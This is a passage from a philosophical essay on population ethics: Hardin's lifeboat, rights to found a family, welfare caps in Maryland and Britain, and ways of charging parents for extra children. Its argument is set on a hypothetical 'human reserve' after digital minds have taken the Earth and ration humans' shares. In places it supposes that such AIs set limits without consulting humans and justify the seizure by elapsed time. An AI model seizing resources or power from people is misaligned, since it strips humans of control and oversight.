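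Sen distinguishes two ways of bringing birth rates down. One overrides people's choices, by law or by withholding jobs and services. The other gives people reasons and means to choose smaller families, including schooling for girls, contraception, lower child mortality and security in old age. He finds no sign of the approaching catastrophe that makes coercion look necessary. World population growth slowed from 2.2% a year in the 1970s to 1.7% between 1980 and 1992. In Bangladesh, where only about 22% of women could read, fertility fell from 7.0 to 4.5 children per woman between 1975 and 1990 as family planning services spread. In Kerala, a poor Indian state, it fell to 1.8 without compulsion, which was lower than the rate China reached using compulsion.

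Hardin had already rejected this kind of argument. In 1974 he wrote that two decades of foreign aid had not produced one undoubted case of slower population growth, and that in France and Ireland growth had risen along with incomes. Over the next two decades, fertility fell in many poor countries. These declines show that feeding people need not lead to ever faster population growth, though they don't show how much of the fall was due to aid.

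Sen's evidence is weaker support for a guarantee that must last forever. He was answering people who claimed the world could not wait for voluntary change, and he accepted that population growth was a real long-term threat to the environment. He also observed that one additional American typically did more damage to the global environment than dozens of Indians and Zimbabweans together, so population size alone was a misleading measure. In a reserve where everyone had an equal share, population size would matter much more.

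### Exclusion as killing

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, then publishing as Onora Nell, challenged the ethics of Hardin's lifeboat in *Lifeboat Earth* (1975). She started from the modest assumption that people have a right not to be killed unjustifiably. If a lifeboat has enough food and water for everybody aboard, she argued, passengers who keep the water to themselves kill anyone who dies of thirst as a result, even if the water was their property. In a boat without enough for everybody, some deaths are unavoidable, so causing one may be justifiable. She thought the world still had enough but soon would not, and concluded that people had a duty to prevent and postpone deaths from famine.

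The shortage didn't happen. Armstrong (2025), in *Lifeboats and their problems*, uses this against both Hardin and O'Neill, since the lifeboat makes hunger look like the result of too many people for the available resources, when it results from how people distribute what they have. But this seems to damage Hardin's argument much more than O'Neill's, because her case against excluding people is strongest when there is enough for everyone.

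Armstrong also complains that the lifeboat image leaves out how the rich got their boat. Hardin himself called Americans of non-Indian ancestry descendants of thieves, but he thought that returning the land would cause chaos and that the law was right to protect recent property. Humans should be wary of that argument, because AI systems that had taken the Earth could also make it once enough time had passed.

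Suppose that a girl is born into a full reserve and her share is too small to live on, while the digital minds outside have far more than they need. If they use force to keep her from their surplus and she dies, O'Neill's reasoning implies that they have killed her. This reasoning protects her much better than Hardin's lifeboat would, but it entitles her only to what she needs to survive, which may be far less than the treaty promised the founders.

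### Which premises depend on Hardin's politics

Hardin was a nativist and a eugenicist. Southern Poverty Law Center's *Garrett Hardin* records that he sat on the boards of the Federation for American Immigration Reform and of the Social Contract Press, which it describes as white-nationalist. Levine's *Garret Hardin and the extreme right* reports that the federation's founder, John Tanton, drew inspiration from him. Commons Network's *Trump and the Tragedy of the Commons* (2019) quotes his 1996 remark that the idea of a multiethnic society was "a disaster". His former department, the UCSB Environmental Studies Program, condemns his white nationalism in its *Statement on Garrett Hardin*. An essay on the history site Bunk reports that he lobbied Congress against sending food to poor countries, but adds that his politics should not automatically condemn his argument.

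In *Lifeboat Ethics* Hardin says he will assume that immigrants and citizens are of equal quality, so that his conclusions depend on numbers alone. But earlier in the essay he predicts that a food bank will let "the less provident and less able" multiply at the expense of abler people. That prediction assumes that people in poor countries are on average inferior. His case against admitting swimmers also assumes that a nation's resources belong to its present citizens, however badly other people need them. One doesn't have to be a racist to believe this, but his argument relies heavily on it and he hardly defends it.

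His nativism also affects what he means by mutual agreement. In *Living on a lifeboat*, Hardin imagines a country with a stable population that permits 1.5 million births a year. If it admits 100,000 refugees, it issues only 1.4 million birth permits the next year. He suggests that refugees might get proportionately fewer permits than natives, and that perhaps only potential parents should vote on admissions, since they would be the ones having fewer children. The refugees would have to accept limits that other people had agreed on, and humans would be in much the same position if digital minds set the limit.

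The calculation about the fund doesn't depend on any of these assumptions, because the result is the same whoever the members are. The argument about conscience requires only that parents pass habits of family size to their children, which can happen through upbringing as well as genes.

### The version that survives

Hardin's argument holds in a narrower form. If every birth creates a new claim on a fixed total, parents don't pay for that claim, and at least one group keeps growing, then the payment per person will eventually fall below any minimum. A society can prevent this by limiting births or by changing who receives a claim. The argument doesn't justify letting a child starve once she has been born.

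It also leaves plenty of time. Hardin wanted to keep the ten spare seats in his lifeboat as a margin of safety, and a treaty could keep a similar margin by leaving births and claims alone until payments fell to twice the minimum. If fertility stayed low, people would never need a further rule. Otherwise, they would have about 70 years to agree on one before payments reached the minimum if the population grew by 1% a year, or 23 years if it grew by 3%.

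## What the right to found a family includes

Hardin knew that compulsory limits on births would conflict with human rights, and he told readers in his 1968 essay to deny the validity of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948). He objected to the idea that only the family may decide its size. However, Article 16 of the Declaration gives adults the right "to marry and to found a family", whatever their race, nationality or religion, without mentioning how many children they may have or who must feed them.

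A right to found a family could contain any of these:

- permission to have children, so that having another one breaks no rule
- protection from people or governments that try to prevent it
- help, when parents cannot manage alone
- support that rises with each child

Someone can have one of these without the others. If a government allows third children but lets employers fire anyone who has one, parents have permission but little protection. If it fines parents for a third child but bans forced abortions, they lack permission but are protected from one way of stopping them. And a state that feeds every hungry child helps a family of eight without necessarily paying eight times as much as it would for one child.

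Only a right to support that rises with each child would require a per-head guarantee.

### What the treaties promise

Article 25 of the Declaration comes closest to promising support that rises with family size. It gives everyone the right to a standard of living adequate for "the health and well-being ...", including food, housing and medical care. A larger family needs more food, so the right seems to grow with it. However, Article 22 makes economic and social rights depend on the "organization and resources of each State". Article 25 also promises security to people who lack a livelihood because of circumstances beyond their control, but governments can disagree about whether having a third child is such a circumstance.

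The Declaration is not a treaty, so in 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two covenants to turn its principles into binding law. Article 23 of the covenant on civil and political rights recognises the right to marry and found a family, again without specifying a number of children. The *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* goes further. Article 10 calls for the widest possible protection and assistance for families, especially while they are raising dependent children. Article 11, reproduced in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Right to an adequate standard of living, including food, water and housing*, adds a right to "the continuous improvement of living conditions". States must work towards these goals as far as their resources allow, so a very rich society would owe families much more than a poor one, although neither article sets an amount per child.

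The European Convention on Human Rights (1950) gives governments more discretion, because its Article 12 protects the right to marry and found a family according to national law. Utrecht University's *Article 16* explains that most people at the time saw marriage as the condition for having a family.

In 1990 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the civil covenant, wrote that the right to found a family implies, in principle, "the possibility to procreate and ...". In a submission, the Fair Start Movement (2021), which campaigns for family planning centred on children's interests, called this a narrowing interpretation that leaves room for competing interests. A "possibility to procreate" sounds like less than a right to any number of children. But the committee went on to say that states' family planning policies should not be "discriminatory or compulsory", which would seem to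 exclude a legal limit on births. A government could still encourage small families or decline to pay for large ones.

### "Freely and responsibly"

People who wanted fewer births helped bring the choice of how many children to have into the language of human rights. In 1967 the American philanthropist John D. Rockefeller 3rd persuaded 30 heads of state to sign a statement on population. According to Geschichte Menschenrechte, a website on the history of human rights, the statement warned that unplanned population growth threatened the world and called the opportunity to decide the number and spacing of one's children a basic human right.

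The following year, representatives of 84 states met in Tehran and adopted the United Nations' *Proclamation of Teheran* (1968) by consensus. UNFPA's *International Conference on Human Rights* describes the proclamation as the first global agreement to affirm this right. Later texts kept most of the wording but changed who holds the right and what help comes with it.

| Text | Who holds the right | Number of children | Help promised |
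|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration, 1948 | men and women of full age | not mentioned | adequate living standard |
| European Convention, 1950 | men and women of marriageable age | not mentioned | none |
| Civil covenant, 1966 | men and women of marriageable age | not mentioned | none |
| Economic covenant, 1966 | everyone, and the family | not mentioned | adequate and improving living standard, assistance to families |
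| Tehran, 1968 | parents | decided "freely and responsibly" | none in the same sentence |
| Bucharest, 1974 | couples and individuals | same | information, education and means |
| Women's convention, 1979 | women, equally with men | same | access to information, education and means |
| Cairo, 1994 | couples and individuals | same | information, education and means |

The "means" in the last three rows are for deciding how many children to have, not for raising them. The UN Population Division notes that the Bucharest plan called for services to prevent unwanted pregnancies and to treat infertility, so that couples could have the number of children they wanted. Governments at Bucharest thus accepted some responsibility for helping people conceive a wanted fourth child, but the plan's right to decide did not include the cost of feeding that child.

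The word "responsibly" makes the right harder to interpret. Under the Bucharest plan, formally the United Nations' *World Population Plan of Action*, people exercising the right should consider the needs of their living and future children and their responsibilities towards the community. A government worried about population growth could treat this as a duty to have fewer children. The plan also made population policy each nation's sovereign right, as UNFPA records.

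Although some governments ran compulsory programmes, other wording in the texts makes it difficult to read "responsibly" as permitting compulsion. The Bucharest plan asked states to respect the right whatever their demographic goals. The United Nations' *Programme of Action of the International Conference on Population and Development*, agreed in Cairo, calls for reproductive health programmes to work "without any form of coercion". The Museum of Contraception and Abortion's *The human right to family planning* compares the main texts and concludes that none of them allows compulsion. I think that is the better reading, because "responsibly" describes how parents should decide and doesn't give anyone the power to overrule them, just as asking citizens to vote responsibly doesn't let officials throw out foolish votes.

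The right is also less secure in law than its frequent repetition suggests. *What does a right to family planning mean?*, by C-Fam, a group that lobbies the UN against abortion, notes that only 84 countries attended the Tehran conference and argues that there is lasting confusion about what the right is. The Tehran, Bucharest and Cairo texts are declarations and plans, which don't bind states as treaties do. The women's convention is a treaty, but its Article 16 is mainly about giving women the same say as men. A law that limited every man and woman to two children would treat them alike, so an objection under Article 16 would have to rest on the word "freely".

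### Maryland's maximum grant

Courts have had to decide whether public support must keep rising with family size. In the US Supreme Court case *Dandridge v. Williams* (1970), several large families challenged Maryland's cap on aid to the poor. The state calculated what each family needed according to its size, but paid none more than about $250 a month. By that calculation, Linda Williams and her eight children needed $296.15. The Garys, a couple with eight children, needed $331.50, so the $250 they received covered about three-quarters of their needs.

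The rule turned a per-head guarantee into a fixed total for each large family, and it affected about one family in thirteen. The families argued that it gave their youngest children nothing. The majority replied that a new child reduced everyone's share of the grant, the first child's as much as the last's. The justices reasoned that, with limited funds, Maryland could either support some families adequately and others less adequately, or give no family enough.

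The court upheld the rule by five votes to three. It accepted that Maryland had legitimate interests in encouraging employment and in keeping a fair balance between families on welfare and families living on low wages. The majority declined to decide whether the rule was wise or humane.

Justice Thurgood Marshall's dissent attacked both parts of this reasoning. He wrote that Maryland had already allowed for the savings of living together when it calculated each family's needs, so it made no sense to claim that large families could cope more easily with less. Few of the parents could work anyway. The lower court had found an employable member in only about 116 of more than 32,000 families, although the state objected that this count left out mothers who headed households. The rule also rewarded families for splitting up. If Williams had sent two children to live with relatives, the family's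 combined support would have risen to $408.

Marshall thought the children were entitled to the money. He compared the cap to laws that disadvantage children born outside marriage, since children have no control over how many siblings they have. But he did not base the children's claim on their parents' freedom to have them. He called the cap's effect on procreation "marginal and indirect at best", unlike that of the compulsory sterilisation law the court had struck down in *Skinner v. Oklahoma* in 1942.

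### Britain's two-child limit

Britain's child tax credit, a payment to families on low incomes, included up to £2,780 a year for each child. Parliament stopped paying this amount for third and later children born on or after 6 April 2017, with exceptions for multiple births, some adopted children, children raised by relatives or friends, and children conceived without consent.

The government's argument was close to Hardin's. In its impact assessment, quoted by the Court of Appeal in *SC and ors v. SSWP and ors* (2019), the government objected that benefits which adjusted automatically to family size removed "the need for families supported by benefits to consider whether they can afford" more children. It considered this unfair to taxpayers and to families outside the benefits system. The government denied that it wanted poor people to have fewer children, and the judges believed it. They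 also found no evidence that the limit had so far changed decisions about family size.

Two lone mothers, whom the court called SC and CB, challenged the law with their children. According to CPAG's *Two child limit challenge*, neither had planned her youngest child. One had medical reasons for not using the pill, the other became pregnant while taking it, and both had moral objections to abortion. When SC's youngest was born, she received an extra £13.70 a week in child benefit, a separate payment with no two-child limit.

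The Court of Appeal held that the limit did not interfere with the right to private and family life or the right to found a family. It added that even if the state had arranged its payments to encourage smaller families, this would not have interfered with people's right to choose how many children to have. In Europe, the duty to provide for basic material needs comes mainly from the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment. That ban protects people only from extreme poverty, and nobody argued that these families were that poor.

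In *R (on the application of SC, CB and 8 children)* (2021), seven UK Supreme Court judges unanimously dismissed a further appeal. They too held that the state has no duty to provide the material means to found a family. Lord Reed, who gave the judgment, called it an ordinary fact of life that incomes don't automatically increase when families do. He said the right to family life does not oblige a state to provide "additional income for every additional child" (Scottish Legal News, *Supreme Court holds ‘two-child’ tax credit limit compatible with ECHR rights*).

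Discrimination was the harder question. The judges accepted that the limit affected more women than men and treated children in large families differently from other children, so the government had to justify it. They found that saving public money and keeping the system fair were legitimate aims, and left Parliament to balance these aims against the children's interests.

The UK Parliament later removed the two-child limit through its *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Act 2026* (2026), which became law on 18 March 2026 and took effect on 6 April. The UK government's *Two-child limit scrapped* estimates that removing the limit will lift 450,000 children out of poverty by the last year of the current parliament. About 560,000 families will gain £5,310 a year on average, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Universal Credit (Removal of Two Child Limit) Bill* (2026).

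No court forced Britain to repeal the two-child limit. Later in 2026, the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge by two survivors of domestic abuse, who argued that the limit's exceptions had been too narrow (*R (LMN and EFG) v Work and Pensions Secretary*, Solicitors Journal, 2026). Support still does not always rise with each child, because Britain caps the total benefits that many households with little or no earned income can receive. A family already at the cap gets nothing extra for a new baby. The day before the repeal became law, the European Court of Human Rights unanimously upheld the cap against a challenge by a lone mother and her small child (Cornwell, *Strasbourg Court judgment on Article 14 ECHR and proportionality*, 2026).

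These rulings are good evidence that courts don't read the right to found a family as including a per-head guarantee, but weaker evidence about what a human reserve should provide. Maryland could point to jobs as another source of income, and British ministers compared families on benefits with families supporting themselves by working. Neither argument makes sense where machines do all the work. Lord Reed also deferred to Parliament because a democratic process can take account of everybody's views. Digital minds who set a limit without consulting humans could not claim the same deference.

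### Whose body it is

Philosophers defend a procreative right, a right to decide whether to have children and how many, on several grounds. One is bodily integrity, a person's right to control what others do to their body. Bodily integrity protects a person equally however many children they have. A doctor who sterilises a woman against her will wrongs her just as much after her sixth child as before her first.

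However, this rules out only certain methods. Neither a fine nor a refusal to enlarge the reserve invades anybody's body, so a woman may have an absolute right not to undergo an abortion and still have no right to a larger payment once her child is born. The distinction becomes less clear if the fine is so large that an abortion is the only way to avoid destitution.

Whether bodily integrity can ground a right to have children also depends on how people reproduce. If artificial wombs could carry a pregnancy from start to finish, a government could stop people from starting one without touching anybody. In Shulman and Bostrom's example of a reactor that makes babies from garden debris, bodily integrity would not protect the person with the reactor. A right to have children by those methods would need some other basis.

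### The value of being a parent

In *Children of Choice* (1994), the American legal scholar John Robertson defended procreative liberty, the freedom to have children or to avoid having them, arguing that these decisions are central to people's identity and to the meaning of their lives. In his view, anyone who wants to restrict this freedom has to show that exercising it would cause substantial harm. He saw it mainly as a right against interference, so it doesn't by itself oblige other people to pay for fertility treatment or for raising a child.

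His presumption has no obvious limit on the number of children it covers. A state would need to show substantial harm before forbidding a fifth child, just as it would for a first, and the fact that the parents already had four would not be enough.

In *One Child* (2016), the philosopher Sarah Conly argues that people have no right to more than one biological child when population growth threatens serious harm. She holds that a right must protect an interest important enough to limit what everyone else may do. Raising a child may be such an interest, but one child satisfies it, and the wish for a second does not outweigh the harm to others. Each family contributes very little to that harm, but Conly thinks this does not excuse the family, just as it would not excuse a polluter. She rejects forced abortion and sterilisation, and wants governments to rely on education, incentives and, if necessary,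 penalties such as fines.

One reply is that people don't usually lose a right by using it once. Somebody who has published one article still has a right to publish another, even if the first was enough for a decent life. Conly can answer that articles use up little that other people need, whereas a child needs food and space for a lifetime. A right to food is a closer comparison, and it doesn't entitle anybody to unlimited meals during a famine. This answer seems fair when resources are scarce, but it makes the limit depend on scarcity and does little to show that the interest in parenthood ends with one child. The Amish, and parents who want their child to have a sister or brother, have reasons for wanting a second child that the first doesn't satisfy.

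A limit of one child per couple is also hard to defend. If every couple had one child, births would fall by about 97% over five generations, although about two children per couple would be few enough to stop growth. In *Why Have Children?* (2012), the philosopher Christine Overall proposes that each adult has a moral responsibility, though not a legal one, to have no more than one child, which comes to two per couple. Conly could reply that a population already doing serious damage needs to shrink, and that her limit is meant to last only as long as the danger. But world fertility is probably already below replacement, so it is less clear that governments need penalties to shrink the population.

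The philosophers Colin Hickey, Travis Rieder and Jake Earl share Conly's worry about population size but would use milder measures. *Population Engineering and the Fight against Climate Change* (2016) defends better access to contraception, campaigns that change how many children people want, and financial incentives. A government will struggle to show that it needs penalties if these measures work, but Conly's case becomes stronger if they fail, as Hardin predicted any appeal to conscience would.

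Robertson and Conly would probably disagree less about a full reserve than about the world today. When one more birth would push other people below what they need to live, the harm is substantial enough to meet Robertson's test. Conly's argument gives no reason to limit births while a reserve is mostly empty. The cases in between are harder. If a share of ten units is enough for a decent life, and growth reduces everyone's share from 100 to 50, people lose half their wealth but nobody becomes poor. Whether that is substantial harm depends on whether they were entitled to the 100 units or only to enough.

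### Equality

A right can be both equal and limited. Everyone gets one vote, for example, and people don't object to being denied a second. A limit of one or two children per person would at least treat would-be parents alike, and it would stop some families from using up room that others might need to become parents at all.

So equality does not give people a right to have as many children as they want, but it does exclude limits that fall on particular groups. *Skinner*, the sterilisation case Marshall mentioned, was about equality. Oklahoma allowed the sterilisation of people repeatedly convicted of crimes such as theft but exempted embezzlers, and the Supreme Court found that the state had no good reason to treat them differently. A fixed fine for a third child would raise a similar problem, because rich people could pay it easily. Fines that rise with income would help, though even a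 limit that is the same for everyone burdens some religious communities much more than other people.

Equality between children, however, supports giving each child the same social protection regardless of how many siblings she has. Article 25 of the Universal Declaration already entitles children to the same protection whether or not their parents are married. A child's claim to a decent minimum is not part of her parents' right to found a family, so it would stand even if they had broken a law by having her.

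### When help has to rise with each child

Refusing more resources can have nearly the same effect as forbidding births. The families in Maryland and Britain could still receive other public help, and some could work. Suppose instead that everyone on the reserve has exactly the minimum, there are no jobs, and the digital minds refuse to supply any more. A pregnant woman there would face no force or fines, but she would know that her baby could be fed only if someone else went without.

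A society with something to spare can help every child who needs it without a full extra share for each birth, because parents or neighbours can take in a child and still have enough. Once nobody has anything to spare, every newborn needs another minimum share, so the duty to help becomes a duty to let support rise by that amount with each child.

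## Whether parents should pay for additional children

If the digital minds outside a full reserve won't supply a newborn's share, either her parents or everybody else on the reserve must give up resources. Hardin objected that sharing the loss gives parents little reason to have fewer children, but a rule can create bad incentives and still be fair. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about what parents and other people owe each other, mostly in the context of schools, parental leave and pensions.

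Most writers on this question discuss only the cost of raising a child, such as food, education and medical care. According to *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children*, they usually assume that society should pay for whatever the child can claim as an adult. On a human reserve, the adult's share is nearly the whole cost, so this assumption already settles most of the question of whether parents should pay.

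### The case for charging parents

Eric Rakowski was a luck egalitarian, meaning he thought a just society should remove inequalities unless they result from people's own choices. In *Equal Justice* (1991), he imagined a society that has divided its resources fairly, in which two people then have a child. He argued that because the child exists through the parents' deliberate or careless actions, nobody else should have to accept less than a fair share. The parents should therefore provide the child's share out of their own.

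Tomlin (2015), in *Should Kids Pay Their Own Way?*, uses characters from *The Flintstones* to explain the appeal of the view that parents should pay. If Fred and Wilma get a pet, they can't ask their neighbours to help with the vet's bills. Someone who also sees raising children as a private project will say the same about the costs of raising their daughter Pebbles. On a reserve the neighbours have more to complain about, because Pebbles, unlike a pet, will acquire a claim to an equal share of everything.

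Others have defended narrower versions. Vallentyne (2002), in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators*, holds that people who have children have only two special duties to others: to ensure that the children don't violate others' rights and don't worsen others' position under principles of equality. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams argued in 1995 that justice may require a tax on parents whose children leave others worse off, but need not require a subsidy for parents whose children happen to benefit others.

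Hodgson (2025) argues in *Parental justice* that the whole approach confuses two meanings of "responsible". A person can be responsible for an action in the sense that others may praise or blame her for it, or in the sense that she has to bear its cost. If a father falls into a coma and a neighbour pays for a taxi to take his child to school, nobody can blame him, but he still owes the fare. Conversely, even if a couple freely and knowingly have a third child, it doesn't follow that they must pay for her. A rule that makes them pay still needs to be justified.

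Rakowski's defence of that rule depends on the resources having been divided fairly before the child arrived. In *My Child, Whose Emissions?*, Olsaretti and Trifan (2025) attack a similar assumption about another fixed total, the carbon that humanity can safely emit. They compare Pat and Pam, who live frugally and have one child, with Noa and Neil, who have none but fly often and drive an SUV everywhere. By one estimate, having one child fewer would save 58.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, while Pat and Pam's green habits save only about 4.5 tonnes each. If all the child's emissions count against her parents, Pat and Pam look like the greedier couple.

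Olsaretti and Trifan reply that the people now alive do not get the whole atmosphere to divide among themselves. Each person's carbon budget is small because people born later will need some too. Olsaretti and Trifan also compare the demand on Pat and Pam to a basic income for every newborn, paid for entirely by her own parents. Rakowski's rule would mean something very close to this on a reserve.

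This seems right about a couple's first two children. If the founders of a reserve had left nothing for the next generation, their division of it would have been unfair from the start. But a division can leave room only for some expected number of people. If the founders planned for two children per couple, the argument gives no reason to think that they also left room for a sixth child.

A charge on parents should cover only their own children. In some estimates from the carbon debate, a person is responsible for half of each child's emissions, a quarter of each grandchild's and so on. If this method were used on the reserve and everyone had two children, each person would owe a full share for every later generation (half of two shares, a quarter of four, an eighth of eight), even though the population wasn't growing.

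### Whether other people gain from children

The standard reply to Rakowski is that children benefit everybody because they grow up to be workers and taxpayers, and according to the principle of fair play, people who gain from others' efforts should do their part. The principle has well-known problems. Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns running a radio programme, and doubted that someone who had merely heard it had to take a turn. Casal and Williams add that most parents don't have children to benefit other people.

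Serena Olsaretti answered in *Children as Public Goods?* (2013) that the state does intend the benefit. It could pay parents higher pensions than other people, since their children's taxes fund the system. Instead, it deliberately shares those taxes with everybody, so she argued that it should share the cost of raising the children too. *Debunking the Stork Theory*, written for the Institute for Family Studies by a co-author of a study on parents' contributions, reports that parents pay about a quarter less net tax than non-parents but contribute more than two and a half times as much when all the time and money they give are counted.

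*Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children* replies to Olsaretti, objecting mainly that today's children will draw pensions too. If each generation is the same size, and taxes and pensions stay the same, an extra person puts in as much as she takes out over her life, so nobody else gains. The paper accepts that state pensions would collapse without a next generation, but notes that private pensions would too, so the benefit doesn't come from the state's decision to share.

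This dispute is settled on a reserve where AI systems do all the work. A person born there has no wages to pay taxes from and draws a share of, say, 100 units, so the others lose 100 units in total. Under Casal and Williams's asymmetry, the state may therefore tax her parents.

Some of the benefits children bring don't depend on their working when they grow up. The reserve will need people to vote, sit on its courts and monitor the digital minds, but having enough children to replace the current population is enough for that. Olsaretti and Trifan would have people share the costs of only as many children as benefit everyone, which they think is likely to include at least one per family in rich countries.

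*Children as Public Goods* (Shields 2025) says political theorists had not examined how much other people should contribute. A reasonable ceiling is what other people gain. If a third child's company and ideas are worth 5 units to everyone outside her family, fairness might require them to pay 5 of the 100 units, leaving someone else to pay the other 95.

In *Children as negative externalities?*, Olsaretti (2017) considers the case in which children impose a net burden and still rejects the view that parents must pay in full. She argues that having and raising children is special and that justice may not treat it like other choices. That could be a good reason to keep sharing the cost, but it is separate from the argument that children benefit others, and it sets no obvious limit on how many children the sharing should cover.

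### Asking the children to repay

Pebbles gains the most from her own upbringing, so Tomlin asks whether she should help pay for it once she grows up. Normally, people can't charge someone for a benefit she didn't ask for. Tomlin makes an exception when the benefit is essential, the recipient can't consent, and the benefit can't wait until she is able to. He imagines people trapped unconscious in a machine. Their rescuers could fairly ask them to help with the cost afterwards, but a hairdresser who trimmed their hair while they were unconscious could not.

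Pebbles might answer that her parents caused her to need all this. Tomlin thinks whether they must pay for that reason depends on how they caused the need. If Bart knocks Lisa unconscious, he has to pay for her treatment, but he doesn't if he risks his life to pull her out of a river and she then needs treatment. Tomlin thinks parents can likewise ask the children to contribute, as long as creating them didn't harm them. He admits the comparison is imperfect, since Lisa was already alive and in danger before Bart jumped in.

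Tomlin proposes that society advance the money for all children and recover it from them on fair terms, so that a child who needed more medical care doesn't owe more than a healthy one.

Suppose that raising a child on the reserve costs 20 units. Pebbles would repay them out of her share of 100, leaving her with 80, while founders who grew up before the rule existed would keep their 100. With no wages, she has nothing else to pay from. If her share were only the 40 units that a decent life requires, repayment would leave her with 20, too little for the life her upbringing was meant to secure. Tomlin's argument also covers only the cost of her upbringing. It can't justify charging Pebbles for her share itself, since she would have to give back 100 units to receive 100.

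### Why children pay when parents do

Charging parents also takes resources from their children. Suppose a couple and their three children have only their five shares of 100 units each, and the law charges the parents 100 units for the third child. If the family pools what is left, each member has 80 units. The three children have together lost 60 of the 100 units, although the law charged only their parents. If the cost were instead spread across the whole reserve of ten billion people, nobody would notice it.

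The reserve could collect the money before the birth, but the child would still grow up in a poorer home. It could wait until the parents died, which would protect her childhood but reduce her inheritance. Or it could take only what the parents had above a protected minimum. That would keep the family out of poverty, but a couple already at the minimum would pay nothing.

Protecting the child also weakens the deterrent, since many parents fear hardship for their children more than for themselves. A law meant to frighten couples out of having a third child would need that child's life to look bad. If the law were meant only to replace the resources the child uses, it could give her a full share and charge her parents a price without implying that anyone had done wrong. This second kind of law is much easier to defend, and the four instruments below are all meant to work that way.

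### Bonds, fees, split shares and licences

Suppose that each person's share is 100 units, that a decent life takes 40, and that shares go back to the reserve at death. The reserve is planned for two children per couple, and parents pay only for additional ones. A poor couple have only their two shares, or 200 units. A rich couple have 5,000 units, including their shares, and want eight children.

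Under a bond scheme, a couple deposits 100 units before each extra birth. The deposit becomes the child's share unless other people have had fewer children than planned by the time she grows up. In that case, she receives a spare share and her parents get their deposit back.

Parents can pay a fee after the birth, and the fee can vary with their wealth. If it is 10% of a couple's original wealth for each extra child, the poor couple pay 20 units and everyone else on the reserve covers the other 80.

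With a split share, parents divide their own shares equally with each extra child. If two parents have 200 units between them and split these with a third child, the parents and that child each get about 67.

The economist Kenneth Boulding proposed tradable birth licences in *The Meaning of the Twentieth Century* (1964). Each young woman would receive certificates for about 2.2 children, divided into tenths of a child, and could buy or sell them. In the example here, every couple starts with two whole licences, and a licence costs 30 units. The price can be below 100 because the buyer's extra child replaces one that the seller could have had.

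| Instrument | Poor couple, planned third child | Poor couple, unplanned third child | Rich couple, eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | parents keep 50 each, child gets 100 | no deposit, so the reserve has to advance 100 | deposit 600, keep 4,400 |
| Fee | parents keep 90 each, child gets 100 | the same | pay 3,000, keep 2,000 |
| Split share | 67 each for parents and child | the same | 25 each from the reserve for parents and six youngest; other 4,800 untouched |
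| Licence | parents keep 85 each, child gets 100 | the reserve buys a licence for 30 and bills the parents | pay 180, keep 4,820 |

The bond is hardest on the poor couple, who can afford one extra child but would have nothing left after a second deposit. Tomlin assumes, as Rakowski does, that everyone had a fair share before having children. If the rich couple's fortune is unjust, the bond lets them use it to buy a larger family. The problem is worse if the reserve is so full that everyone has exactly 40 units, because no couple can then pay a bond, a fee or half a share without falling below the minimum. A licence still doesn't require a new share from the reserve, but no couple can afford to buy a licence.

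The bond can't cover an unplanned birth, because nobody has paid in advance and the child still needs her share. The other three schemes could still charge the parents, but it is less clear that they should. Rakowski would charge careless parents, but charging careful ones seems harsh. If a contraceptive fails in 1% of couples a year, about a tenth of couples who rely on it for ten years after their second child will conceive another. Each couple could pay 10 units into an insurance fund, which would cover the full 100 for each child born this way. Matthew Clayton, whom Tomlin cites, also uses the idea of insurance to spread the cost of children among parents. A woman who becomes pregnant through rape should owe nothing.

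The policies have different faults when the family is rich. A split share gives the six youngest children 25 units each, less than they need for a decent life, while their parents have 4,800, so the law would have to make the parents add to the children's shares. The fee charges the parents 3,000 units for six children whose shares cost 600. The surplus of 2,400 would cover what the reserve loses on thirty poor couples with a third child each, but Rakowski's argument justifies only the 600. The rest is a tax on wealth that needs a separate justification. Bonds and licences recover no more than the cost, but they hardly restrain this couple.

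How much money people have is a poor guide to whether they want a large family. An Amish couple with eight children and only their own two shares, 200 units in total, could not pay a bond of 600. Six licences would take 180 of their units. They could just afford the fee of 120, which would leave them with exactly 40 each, but other people would have to provide the remaining 480.

### Who would sell and who would buy

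Boulding expected that trade in licences to have children would make incomes more equal. The rich would buy them, have many children and become poorer, while the poor would sell them and become richer.

The economist David de la Croix and the philosopher Axel Gosseries tested this with a mathematical model in *Population Policy through Tradable Procreation Entitlements* (2009) and found that the result depends on the price of a licence. Time spent on a child costs well-paid parents more in lost earnings, so the rich start out with fewer children and spend more on educating each one. When licences are cheap, the poor therefore buy them from the rich, and inequality grows. But the same price takes a bigger share of a poor couple's income. If it is high enough, the poor have so many fewer children that they become the sellers, and money flows to them as Boulding predicted.

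Suppose that at a licence price of 5 units, poor couples have three children and rich couples have one, so each poor couple pays 5 units to a rich one. At 60 units, rich couples might have three children and poor couples one, and each poor couple would receive 60 units. The model also implies that limiting births raises the average education of the next generation. A worldwide scheme would redistribute more to poor countries if each country received licences in proportion to its existing birth rate instead of an equal number per person.

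De la Croix and Gosseries also model the opposite scheme, for a society that wants more births. People who have fewer children than their quota must buy exemptions from people who have more, and this helps the poor. On a reserve with today's birth rates, licences to have children would be worthless because there would be more of them than people wanted.

If births reached the limit, a reserve without jobs would probably resemble the expensive case from the start. Nobody would lose wages by raising a child, so the rich would no longer have that reason to keep their families small, and any price would still be harder for the poor to pay. Incomes would become more equal, but the chance to be a parent would become less equal. A poor couple who sold both licences at 60 units each would have 320 units instead of 200, but no right to a child. The reserve could forbid couples to sell their last licence,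 but those who never wanted children would then lose 60 units, and with fewer licences for sale, the price would rise for everybody else.

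## What Rawls's theory asks of a growing people

Bonds, fees and licences divide the cost of a child among people alive at the same time. They do not settle what one generation owes the next, or whether it owes more when the next is larger. The answer bears on how large the population of a just society may or should be, which Olsaretti calls the Numbers Question in *Egalitarian Justice, Population Size and Parents' Responsibility for the Costs of Children*. She observes that theorists of equality have mostly avoided this question by taking population size as given. The American philosopher John Rawls mostly did so too, but he developed a theory of what generations owe each other and, late in life, wrote a few pages on population.

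### Just savings

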